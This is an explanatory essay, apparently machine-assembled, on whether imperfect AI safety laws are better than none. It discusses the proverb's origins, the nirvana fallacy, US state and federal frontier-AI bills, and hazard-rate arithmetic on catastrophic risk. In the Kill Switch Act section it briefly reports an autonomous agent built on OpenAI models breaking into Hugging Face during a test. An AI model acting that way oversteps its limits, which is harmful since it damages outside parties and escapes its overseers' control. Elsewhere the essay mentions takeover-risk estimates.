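# Is an Imperfect AI Safety Law Better Than None? The "Perfect Is the Enemy of the Good" Argument

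## The saying, the laws in dispute and what "imperfect" means

"The perfect is the enemy of the good" is a proverb about what people can lose by holding out for something better. It has become a standard argument for AI safety bills, which aim to reduce the chance that advanced AI systems cause serious harm, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control over the systems. Many of these bills apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Supporters often concede that a bill has faults and that the technology will soon outpace it, but they would pass it anyway because they think some protection now is better than none.

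In this argument, an imperfect law is one that its own supporters agree is too weak, badly aimed, too costly or likely to become outdated. The definition includes their agreement because supporters who see no fault in a bill can defend it without the proverb.

### Voltaire and the wise Italian

The English proverb comes from Voltaire, who credited it to an Italian he did not name. According to *Quotations about*, a page on the quotations website WIST, he used the Italian, *il meglio è l'inimico del bene*, in a letter to the Duc de Richelieu dated 18 June 1743. He quoted it again in his *Questions sur l'Encyclopédie* in 1770, and in 1772 he opened a comic verse tale, *La Bégueule* ("The Prude"), with a French version. Montesquieu had written almost the same sentence around 1726. The French *le mieux* can mean either "the better" or "the best"; the English version added "perfect".

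In Voltaire's tale, Arsène, a young Parisian with a devoted husband and an easy life, is bored and persuades her fairy godmother to take her to an enchanted palace. Within days the palace bores her too. She slips out through a gap in the wall, the palace vanishes, and by nightfall she is in a wilderness at the mercy of a charcoal burner. The godmother concludes that nothing is more dangerous than leaving what is good in order to be better off. Voltaire limits this rule in his opening lines. He says people should keep seeking the better in prudence, goodness, talent and knowledge, and should avoid chasing a fantasy in everything else.

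Arsène already has something good and throws it away, while a legislator who votes down a flawed bill refuses something that nobody has yet. Read strictly, the tale therefore favours whoever defends the present arrangement, who in a dispute over AI could as easily be a company content with no regulation as the sponsor of a bill. The modern use also depends on the idea that delay does harm. Robert Watson-Watt, the British radar pioneer, added that idea when he recommended giving people the third-best device to go on with, because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes".

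Applied to policy, the proverb means judging a bill against what will actually happen if it fails, and against an ideal bill only if the legislature would really pass it. Failure may lead to years without any law, a stronger bill next session, or a patchwork of state laws and company promises. People who accept the proverb can still disagree about which of these to expect.

### The nirvana fallacy and its opposite

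Economists have a more exact version of the same rule. In "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint" (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 1969), Harold Demsetz complained that much of the economics of public policy compares existing, imperfect arrangements with an ideal norm. He called this the nirvana approach, and later writers have called the mistake the nirvana fallacy. He contrasted it with a "comparative institution approach", in which the choice is between real alternatives. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) opens with this passage.

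Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach invites three further errors. People commit the "grass is always greener" fallacy when they assume that an untried arrangement will work better because the present one has visible faults. They commit the "free lunch" fallacy when they count the benefits of a change but overlook its drawbacks, and the "people could be different" fallacy when they judge an arrangement against one that would work only if people behaved differently. Those who want to wait for a better AI bill make similar errors. The later bill looks better to them partly because no lobbyist has worked on it yet, waiting seems harmless, and they expect the next legislature to be more patient and better informed than this one.

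Demsetz originally aimed the nirvana charge at people who wanted the state to step in, not at hesitant legislators. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* names his target as fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, and a blog post, *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), identifies the work as Arrow's 1962 paper on how economies allocate resources to invention. Arrow had argued that free markets would spend too little on research compared with an ideal allocation, and saw this as a case for public funding. Demsetz replied that falling short of an ideal does not show that government would do any better.

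This makes it hard for either side of the AI debate to claim Demsetz as its own. Both have to compare what the real alternatives would do, because falling short of perfection is not enough to rule out either a bill or current safety practice.

Supporters who skip that step make the opposite error of backing any bill because it is something. The British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* gave this reasoning its best-known form: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it. The reasoning usually goes wrong by assuming that there would be nothing in the bill's place.

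The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives on the oversight of frontier models, would as introduced bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Calling such a bill "better than nothing" misdescribes the choice, because without it the states remain free to legislate. The bill should be compared with the state laws it would displace or prevent, and a weak federal law could be worse than those. On 19 November 2026 one of the bill's two authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones standing. That change would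 make "better than nothing" a much fairer description. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Four ways to be imperfect

People who call a bill imperfect may mean different things, and the proverb is a much better reply to some of these complaints than to others.

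The complaint may be that the bill is too weak. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a frontier model, but only on a finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A power that starts only when catastrophe is imminent may start too late. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected to a similar limit in an industry-written draft of October 2026, as Common Dreams reported. The proverb is most convincing as a reply to this kind of complaint. People still die in cars with seat belts, but that is no reason to remove the belts. If a weak power would stop even a few disasters and impose little burden, its weakness alone does not justify voting against it. This reply assumes that a small measure reduces risk at least slightly,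 which some advocates of an outright ban on superintelligence deny, and that passing it does not make a stronger one less likely.

A bill may instead be badly aimed. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. On a plain reading, the bill would not cover a breach that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which an autonomous agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to misbehave). Broadband Breakfast points out that the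 breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that an attack on an outside company was no longer part of the test, but the model would still have been unreleased.

The proverb is only a partial answer to this sort of complaint. The bill could still do good when a released system goes wrong, and supporters can fairly count that in its favor, but they can't claim that it would prevent another Hugging Face incident. A bad definition is also often easy to fix before the vote. When a single amendment would produce the better bill, asking for it isn't holding out for perfection.

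Other objections concern cost. Colorado's SB 24-205 places duties on the developers of AI systems and on the businesses that use them to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but warned of the burden on industry and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In the federal debate, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns against "heavy-handed" rules and asks for ones that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The proverb hardly answers a critic who thinks a bill's costs outweigh its benefits. That critic is already comparing the bill with having no bill, as Demsetz recommended, and concludes that it would make things worse. Replying that the perfect is the enemy of the good assumes that the bill is good, which is the point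 in dispute. Only an estimate of the harm averted and the costs imposed could settle it.

Some bills will soon be outdated, and the Kill Switch Act is again an example. It covers only systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, the Act applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, so a future system as dangerous as today's largest may cost well under $100 million to train and fall outside the law. The proverb applies fairly well here, because a law that works for two years gives two years of protection, and its later failure is no reason to go without it in the meantime. It is harder to say how much those two years are worth, which depends on how much of the danger falls within them, what companies must spend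 to comply, and whether the legislature comes back to update the figure or regards the matter as closed.

### The laws in dispute

The argument has had its run in the United States and Europe over a small number of measures. In order of date:

- **May 2024, Colorado, SB 24-205:** Polis signed this law on discrimination by AI systems in consequential decisions.
- **August 2024, European Union, AI Act:** a regulation covering many uses of AI, and the largest general-purpose models, entered into force.
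- **September 2024, California, SB 1047:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed this bill on safety duties for frontier developers.
- **September 2025, California, SB 53:** Newsom signed a narrower successor built around transparency.
- **December 2025, New York, RAISE Act:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's own frontier safety law.
- **2025–26 session, Illinois, SB 315:** a frontier safety bill that followed California's lead.

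Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, won a seat in the US House in November 2026. Crowell & Moring says his federal programme includes safety standards that outsiders verify, fines for violations, and whistleblower protection.

### December 2026

Congress had by then passed no binding law on the safety of frontier models. Instead, the country had a voluntary federal accord that President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and allows for later regulation. Trump has spoken of the industry "self-policing". A federal bill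 should be compared with what would exist without it, which includes the accord. The accord should not count for much in that comparison, since a company that abandons its promises breaks no law by doing so.

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats both chambers of the Congress that convenes in January 2027, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Bills lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass them, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would have to reintroduce them. Lieu wanted his bill passed before the session ended.

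AP found no consensus on which core ideas could reach a final bill, or on whether a federal law should override the states. Proposals ranged from mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation to the permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September. Between these was the legislated slowdown that Amodei outlined on 30 November. A new campaign group called Irreplaceable wanted all frontier development halted. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write a good law. If he is right, a legislature could have both a stopgap and a carefully drafted law, but it would first have to pass the pause, which is itself a drastic law.

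Londono notes that any bill from the new majority will also have to survive a veto from an administration that wants to keep regulation light. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when every member votes. On the November count, Democrats are about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate, so in January they will probably have to choose between a bill that Trump or enough Republicans can accept and a stronger one that fails.

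## The argument for passing an imperfect law

People who quote the proverb in defence of a bill are relying on an argument that they seldom spell out. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a serious risk of catastrophe before any better law could take effect.
2. This law would reduce that risk.
3. Its costs are smaller than the benefit of reducing the risk.
4. Passing it would not spoil the chances of a better law.
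5. So the legislature should pass it.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is decades away will reject premise 1, while a campaigner for a complete ban may accept it but deny that a transparency law reduces the danger at all. An industry lobbyist is more likely to dispute premise 3. People who want strong regulation and fear that a weak law will satisfy the public may doubt premise 4.

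The list leaves something out. A legislature that waits can learn more about the technology before committing itself, and it gives up part of that freedom if it acts today. Adding this consideration and writing everything as a sum gives the net gain from passing the law, G:

G = B − C − I − D

B is the harm the law averts, which is the damage a catastrophe would do multiplied by how much the law lowers its probability. C is what the law costs companies, their customers and the government. I is the value of the flexibility the legislature gives up by fixing rules before it knows more. D is how much passing the law hurts the chances of a better one. If G is above zero, the legislature should pass the law.

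All four terms are differences between passing the law now and waiting, which means voting the bill down and accepting whatever follows. B therefore leaves out any harm that existing state laws, company promises or a later bill would have prevented anyway. If a stronger law is certain to replace this one in a year, B includes only the harm this law prevents during that year. When a developer already publishes a safety plan voluntarily, a duty to publish one costs it little and adds little safety, although it does stop the developer from quietly dropping the plan.

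The formula supports passing a law in more cases than the premises do. Premise 4 requires D to be zero, but under the formula a law that slightly hurts the chances of a better one can still be worth passing if B is large. D can also be negative, when one law makes the next easier to pass. Nobody has good figures for these terms for AI laws, so the formula is mostly useful for identifying which term an objection is about.

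### A bird in the hand

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the argument most fully in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He defended New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. At that stage the bill applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety and security protocol for their most powerful models and take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general could sue developers that did not comply.

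Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general and thinks the average AI bill is technologically illiterate and unworkable. But he was puzzled that writers who took catastrophic risk seriously, and said they wanted narrow laws aimed at it, kept opposing such laws when legislatures produced them. He thought opposing them was a mistake because the likely result was a worse law or none.

He also thought time was short. In four years, language models had gone from "useless curiosities" to elite programmers, and many people close to the industry expected systems smarter than most knowledge workers in less than four more years. Meanwhile, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Salib concluded that accepting the available bill was "the expected-value-maximizing strategy".

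Despite that phrase, he offers no estimate of how much the RAISE Act would reduce the risk. He argues that the bill is cheap and that the danger is large and near, and leaves readers to infer that B exceeds C. That inference is reasonable if the bill changes what companies do. But the size of the danger is no reason to pass the bill if they would write the same protocols and take the same precautions without it.

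### What the critics wrote

Salib was answering three writers. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had criticised the RAISE Act two weeks earlier. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, had criticised California's SB 1047 in 2024. Salib summarises their arguments fairly, but he leaves out some that are harder to answer.

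Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, argued that the largest labs would treat penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones as a routine expense, but that such penalties could put a small lab out of business. Labs below the threshold would also spend money preparing to cross it. He expected an understaffed attorney general to pursue smaller labs, because the big ones had better lawyers and more compliance staff. He doubted that a lab could know before release whether its model posed an "unreasonable" risk, and predicted ever-longer test reports that might amount to "accountability theatre". The bill also required yearly outside audits, and he thought there were too few qualified auditors to do them.

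Frazier, a former clerk at the Montana Supreme Court, wrote that state judges often get little continuing education in technical subjects. The first few to interpret a phrase such as "reasonable protections" might misunderstand the technology, and later courts would feel bound to follow their mistaken rulings. Salib does not mention this worry.

In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) thought SB 1047 was unclear about when a model counts as the cause of a disaster. If a Russian speaker used ChatGPT to draft a phishing message and sent it to an American power plant, for example, they thought it would be hard to say whether OpenAI caused the resulting damage. They doubted that California, with a $60 billion deficit and state pay scales, could hire the experts it would need, and they warned of a patchwork of state rules. Their most fundamental objection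 was that California's legislature could set the balance between safety and innovation for the whole country, because most of the leading labs are there, even though most Americans can't vote in the state.

They also conceded that SB 1047 and laws like it are "a good bet" for anyone convinced that there is a substantial near-term risk of catastrophe and that preventing it is worth a delay to useful AI. But they objected that Americans disagree about both points, and that a single state should not settle the matter for the rest of the country.

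### Objections that would defeat any law

Salib's main reply is that these criticisms "tip easily into fully general objections", which would apply to any law. All statutes contain some vague terms. All regulators are short of resources and have to choose whom to pursue, and the same fine hurts a small company more than a large one.

He is mostly right about vagueness. Frazier himself says that researchers and labs have proposed many protections without reaching a consensus, and a legislature can hardly write a precise rule when experts haven't agreed on one. More precise laws have a weakness too. California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish documents. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) says that Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. A vaguer duty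 to act reasonably would at least have let the attorney general question whether the precautions were adequate.

Governments differ greatly in how well they can enforce AI safety laws. Bullock thinks highly of the state laws, but his concern about Illinois is much like Frazier's. Illinois's frontier safety law requires outside audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and AI companies hire and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for this business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards, and he thinks Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for this kind of work. Weak state enforcement is therefore a reason to prefer a federal law, if one is available.

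The shortage of auditors is a good reason to amend the RAISE Act but a poor reason to defeat it, because the shortage is a problem for only one clause, which the legislature could have delayed or deleted.

Salib's reply does not answer Ball and Rozenshtein's complaint about California deciding for everyone, since that complaint applies only to state laws. He treats the preference for federal law as a rule of thumb that usually leads to better laws, and says people should drop it when it does not. But Ball and Rozenshtein were asking who has the right to decide, and even a very good state law leaves that question open. G has no term for that question either. How much the question should matter depends partly on how intrusive the law is. Salib points out that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both let companies choose their own safeguards, which makes it less troubling for one state to go first.

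When an objection does apply to every law, no rival bill would avoid the drawback, but it still counts when the alternative is no law. Frazier concluded that the RAISE Act "risks doing more harm than good", and pointing out that other laws share its defects does not refute that.

Most of Frazier's criticisms are reasons to expect less good from the law, not more harm, which weakens his case. If the fines are too small to deter anyone and the attorney general is too busy to sue, the law will achieve little but also do little harm. To show that it would do net harm, he has to rely on his other points: enforcement that falls mainly on small labs, bad precedents, and rules that differ from state to state.

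### What the law costs

Salib answers the worry about small companies by pointing to the $100 million threshold. He says very few startups have training budgets that large, and those that do can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it. This resolves most of the worry, but not Frazier's concern about labs just below the threshold. Fines also add less to C than their size suggests, because a fine moves money from a company to the state without using it up. Staff time, audits and delays to useful products add more. A fine set as a share of revenue would address both parts of Frazier's complaint, since it could deter a very large company without ruining a small lab.

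How long a law lasts also affects whether it is worth its cost. Suppose a law averts $50 million of expected harm a year, and costs $40 million to set up and $20 million a year to run. If I and D are zero, it recovers its set-up cost in 16 months. It loses $10 million overall if a better law replaces it after one year, and gains $50 million if it lasts three years. The loss shrinks or disappears if the replacement can use the same safety plans and trained staff, as it probably could if it were a stronger version of the same law.

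The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, which calculated in November 2025 that the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode the various state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, 131 of which were enacted in 2025 alone by the group's count, so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of one safety law that applies to a few very large developers.

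The same is true of some of the industry's examples. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told a panel in December that inconsistent rules weigh most on smaller businesses and may drive some services out of a state. He described a conflict between laws that require websites to verify users' ages and laws that limit the personal data they can collect to do it. That is a real difficulty, but frontier safety laws don't cause it.

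Salib replied to the patchwork objection that the first safety law could not create a patchwork, because there was nothing for it to conflict with, and that later states might find it easier to copy a good law than to write their own. So far he has been right about the copying. California legislated first, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says New York's law "harmonizes directly with existing rules" instead of adding to the patchwork. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. The laws still differ in some ways, such as the audits in Illinois, and three states are a small sample. But a company that has written a safety framework for California already does most of what the other two require.

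### Naming a better law

Salib argues that people who reject a state bill and call for federal action instead should be able to say what a better law would look like and have reason to believe that Congress will offer it. He found little of either in his opponents' articles. Frazier wanted a "diverse, agile, and technically informed governance ecosystem" under federal leadership, which is a general aim, not yet a bill. Ball and Rozenshtein were more specific, but mostly about how Congress could stop the states from regulating AI models.

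The test is fair to people who say they want a law, but it doesn't work against those who think having no law may be the right policy, because that option is always available. Ball and Rozenshtein were close to this position. They suspected that Congress had left AI models unregulated as "a deliberate choice rather than the result of partisan gridlock or incompetence", in which case there was no gap for the states to fill.

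The test is also too strict if it treats a better law as either available or unavailable. A better bill with an even chance of passing next year is worth something today. Its value depends on how much it improves on the present bill and how much could go wrong in the meantime.

Bullock's 2026 article contains an objection that passes Salib's test. It reviews the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated for comment. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do net harm as written because it would override too many state laws. He thought a better law would be the same one with a narrower override and stronger federal powers. He had some reason to think that law was available, since Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix other faults he had identified. He also wrote that doing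 nothing indefinitely was "no longer a defensible course of action".

Trahan's November revision of the pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, made roughly the change he wanted. Salib had guessed that "a random draw from the congressional hat" would be worse than the New York bill. Members of Congress have drafted something better than he guessed, but Congress has not passed anything.

### Repair after enactment

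Supporters of a flawed bill often promise to fix it later. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, gave a reason to believe them in *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, a Los Angeles Times op-ed published in September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision. Lin accepted that the industry's objections had merit and that the bill would very likely need further amendment. But he argued that if Newsom vetoed it, opponents would claim victory and have little reason to work on an alternative, because having no regulation suited them. If Newsom signed it, they would have to live with its defects and would have "considerable incentive" to help correct them. In terms of the formula, Lin was claiming that D is negative.

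Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, had backed the bill the month before, although late amendments had removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he feared that defeat would persuade people that "Big Tech always wins" and so damage later efforts. He also warned that passage could hurt those efforts, because legislators would be tempted to think AI "has been taken care of".

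Lin is right that a law in force gives companies a reason to negotiate, but they may want a weaker one. Colorado's Governor Polis wanted changes to the state's 2024 act, and in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued, he signed a replacement built around notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Lin was also too pessimistic about a veto. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but California had a narrower law within about a year.

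His best evidence comes from before the vote, when Anthropic asked for specific changes to SB 1047 and got many of them. Anthropic's chief executive then said that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The company negotiated while the bill was still in the legislature, so the prospect of a law may be enough to get at least some companies to negotiate. Lin thought most other companies opposed the bill on principle.

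### Federal law after the November elections

In June 2025 Salib wrote that there would be no federal action on AI safety "anytime soon". He was right about legislation for at least eighteen months, as Congress passed no binding safety rules for frontier models. The Senate did vote 99 to 1 that July to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

The executive branch did more than Bullock expected. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock sees this as a reason to legislate. Without a statute, he argues, officials will keep improvising with powers that were not designed for AI and may not stand up in court.

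The elections put Democrats in charge of writing the bills but did less to change which bills can become law. Democrats plan to require independent testing of advanced systems and to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). But their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills. They therefore need Republican votes even for a bill that Trump would sign.

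Trump may not sign many bills. Before the elections, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Afterwards, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI (MeriTalk, *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*). The law firm Jones Walker thinks Congress probably can't enact a different AI policy without his signature (*AI After The Midterms*, 2026).

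Democrats also disagree with each other. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that their proposals range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies modelled on the one for banks, and warns that many may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

A narrow bill with support from both parties has the best chance of passing, and the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are the obvious candidates. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety. Yet in September the Senate blocked a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, that would have required developers to include a way for humans to shut down their systems.

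Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the one that authorises defence spending. House leaders of both parties already support using that bill to restrict exports of AI chips. But limiting sales to China is politically easier than regulating American companies, so their support is weak evidence that they would back rules for those companies too.

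A strong safety law that Trump opposes is therefore very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029. A weaker one that he would accept could pass in 2027, but Congress has so far given little reason to count on it.

For state legislators, then, the case for passing an imperfect law now is about as strong as it was in 2025, and more such laws may soon be within reach, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments. But one of Salib's reassurances, that Congress could still override bad state laws if they began to multiply, is now weaker. Ball and Rozenshtein had already argued against keeping that power in reserve, because AI companies decide on investments years in advance and even a few years' delay could be very costly. National Law Review now considers a congressional override "far less likely" than before the elections. A badly drafted state law would therefore be harder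 to get rid of, so states have a good reason to copy the ones that already work tolerably well.

Members of Congress who hold out for a strong law may have to wait until after a new president takes office in January 2029. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a three-year federal override of state laws, but his point applies just as well to this wait.

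A crisis could bring the better law sooner. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation is much more likely than people expect. He may be right, but a law that Congress passes in response to a disaster comes too late to prevent it, so the chance of a better law after a crisis is a poor reason to turn down a modest bill now.

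## What temporary protection is worth

An AI safety law that takes effect in 2027 may work well for only two or three years before the technology outgrows it or a later legislature repeals it. The value of those years depends on the kind of harm and, for the worst harms, also on what happens after the law stops working.

### Harms that happen every year

Cyberattacks are the simplest case. Suppose criminals using AI cost a country $10 billion a year and a law cuts the damage by 5%. The law saves $500 million a year, or $1.5 billion over three years. If it lapses and the attacks return to their old level, the country has still saved $1.5 billion. An attack on one hospital in 2031 doesn't undo the benefit to another that kept its records safe in 2028.

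This sum works only if the law prevents attacks, and some laws may only postpone them. Suppose a safeguard stops criminals from using this year's model to break into a bank. If the bank never fixes the flaw they would have used, they may get in with next year's model. The bank has still gained a year in which its money was safe and it could have fixed the flaw, but that is worth much less than preventing the loss altogether.

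### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI are different because avoiding either in one year does not rule it out in the next. The calculation therefore uses the hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not already happened.

Suppose the hazard is 2% a year and a law cuts it by a tenth, to 1.8%, for three years. These figures are also illustrative. Without the law, the chance of getting through the three years is 0.98³, or 94.12%. With the law, it is 0.982³, or 94.70%, a gain of 0.58 percentage points. A law that cut the hazard by only a hundredth would gain about 0.06 points. Nobody has shown which figure is closer to the truth for a law such as California's SB 53.

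If the hazard falls to zero after year three, the gain is permanent. Anyone who survives the three years is safe, so the law has raised the chance of a long future by 0.58 points.

If the hazard stays at 2% forever, the catastrophe is bound to happen eventually, and the law only postpones it. The average wait is about 50 years, and the law lengthens it by about 0.3 years, or three and a half months. The chance of surviving the next century would be about 13%, and the law would raise it by only 0.08 percentage points.

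For futures in between, we can add up the hazards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives the standard formula: if the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe that year is about 11%. The illustrative law removes 0.002 a year for three years, or 0.006 in total. Its permanent benefit is roughly 0.006 multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining danger. If the hazard starts at 2% a year and halves every ten years, the chance of surviving for good is about 75%, and the law adds about 0.4 percentage points to it.

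People alive today have less reason to care which of these futures occurs. For someone who would live another 40 years without a catastrophe, the law adds about 82 days of life expectancy if the hazard vanishes after year three, and about 59 days if it stays at 2% forever. Someone who wants protection for their own lifetime can therefore support the law without a view on what happens centuries from now. The distant future makes a large difference mainly to people who also count future generations.

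### A single dangerous passage

The example treats AI as a steady source of danger, but much of the danger might come at one moment, such as the first launch of a system far more capable than people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called these state risks and step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, so the total risk grows over time. One example is the risk of nuclear war while countries keep nuclear arsenals. A step risk comes from making a particular change and ends once the change is complete. According to Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks "transition risks".

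Suppose all the danger comes from a single step in year five, which has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the law lapses at the end of year three. The law's direct protection is then worth nothing, because the chance of catastrophe in year five is still 10%.

The law could still help through what it leaves behind. Developers may have learned from three years of incident reports, engineers may have better methods for shutting systems down, and the state may have inspectors who know what to look for. If these together cut the danger of the step by a twentieth, the gain would be half a percentage point, nearly as much as the law's direct protection gained in the earlier example. A law that requires companies to write documents nobody reads would leave much less behind.

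Even a short law has some direct value, because no legislature knows when the step will come. If the step is equally likely to come in each of the next ten years, a three-year law has a 30% chance of being in force when it does. If the law would then cut the danger from 10% to 9%, it lowers the danger by 0.3 percentage points on average.

AI probably poses both kinds of risk. In Gan's model of an AI company, running the current model carries a state risk each month, and moving to a stronger model carries a step risk that depends on how much more capable it is. His numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the 18 months the group expects between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the scenario, the probability of catastrophe over those months is 75%. Gan cites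 much lower estimates: surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, and the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

Gan assumes that the risk in this scenario rises steeply with capability, so about three quarters of it falls in the last three months. A law that lapsed after month 15 could therefore act directly on only about a quarter of the risk. Direct safeguards are worth most late in the period, whereas safety research is worth most early, because a method discovered in month one can protect every later model, provided that it still works on stronger systems.

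### Whether the danger will pass

Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has been in an unusually dangerous period since it built nuclear weapons. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. AI is the largest part of his estimate, at 1 in 10, while natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes come to about 1 in 10,000. He thinks such a high risk cannot last, because humanity will either bring it under control or succumb to it. At 1 in 6 per century, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries is about 16%.

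If Ord is right and humanity brings the risk under control, a small reduction in risk now is extremely valuable, because it improves the chance of reaching a very long and much safer future. But his argument that the risk cannot last shows only that a long future requires the risk to fall, not that it will fall.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, explains in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023) why this gap matters so much. In his simplest model, every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through it by f × r. Getting through it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. Multiplying the two gives the benefit:

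f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. A higher risk makes protection more urgent, but it also means that the people saved can expect a shorter future, and these two effects cancel out.

The three-year law follows the same pattern. It cuts a constant hazard of 2% a year by a tenth and adds about 0.3 years of expected survival, a tenth of the law's duration. If the hazard were five times as great, at 10% a year, the law would add slightly less, 0.27 years.

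The result is much larger if later risk is low. Suppose this century's risk is Ord's 1 in 6, and a policy cuts it by a tenth. If every later century is just as dangerous, the policy is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk falls to 1 in 1,000 in every later century, the policy is worth about 17 centuries. Ord and Thorstad could therefore agree about the present danger and still disagree by a factor of more than 100 about the value of reducing it.

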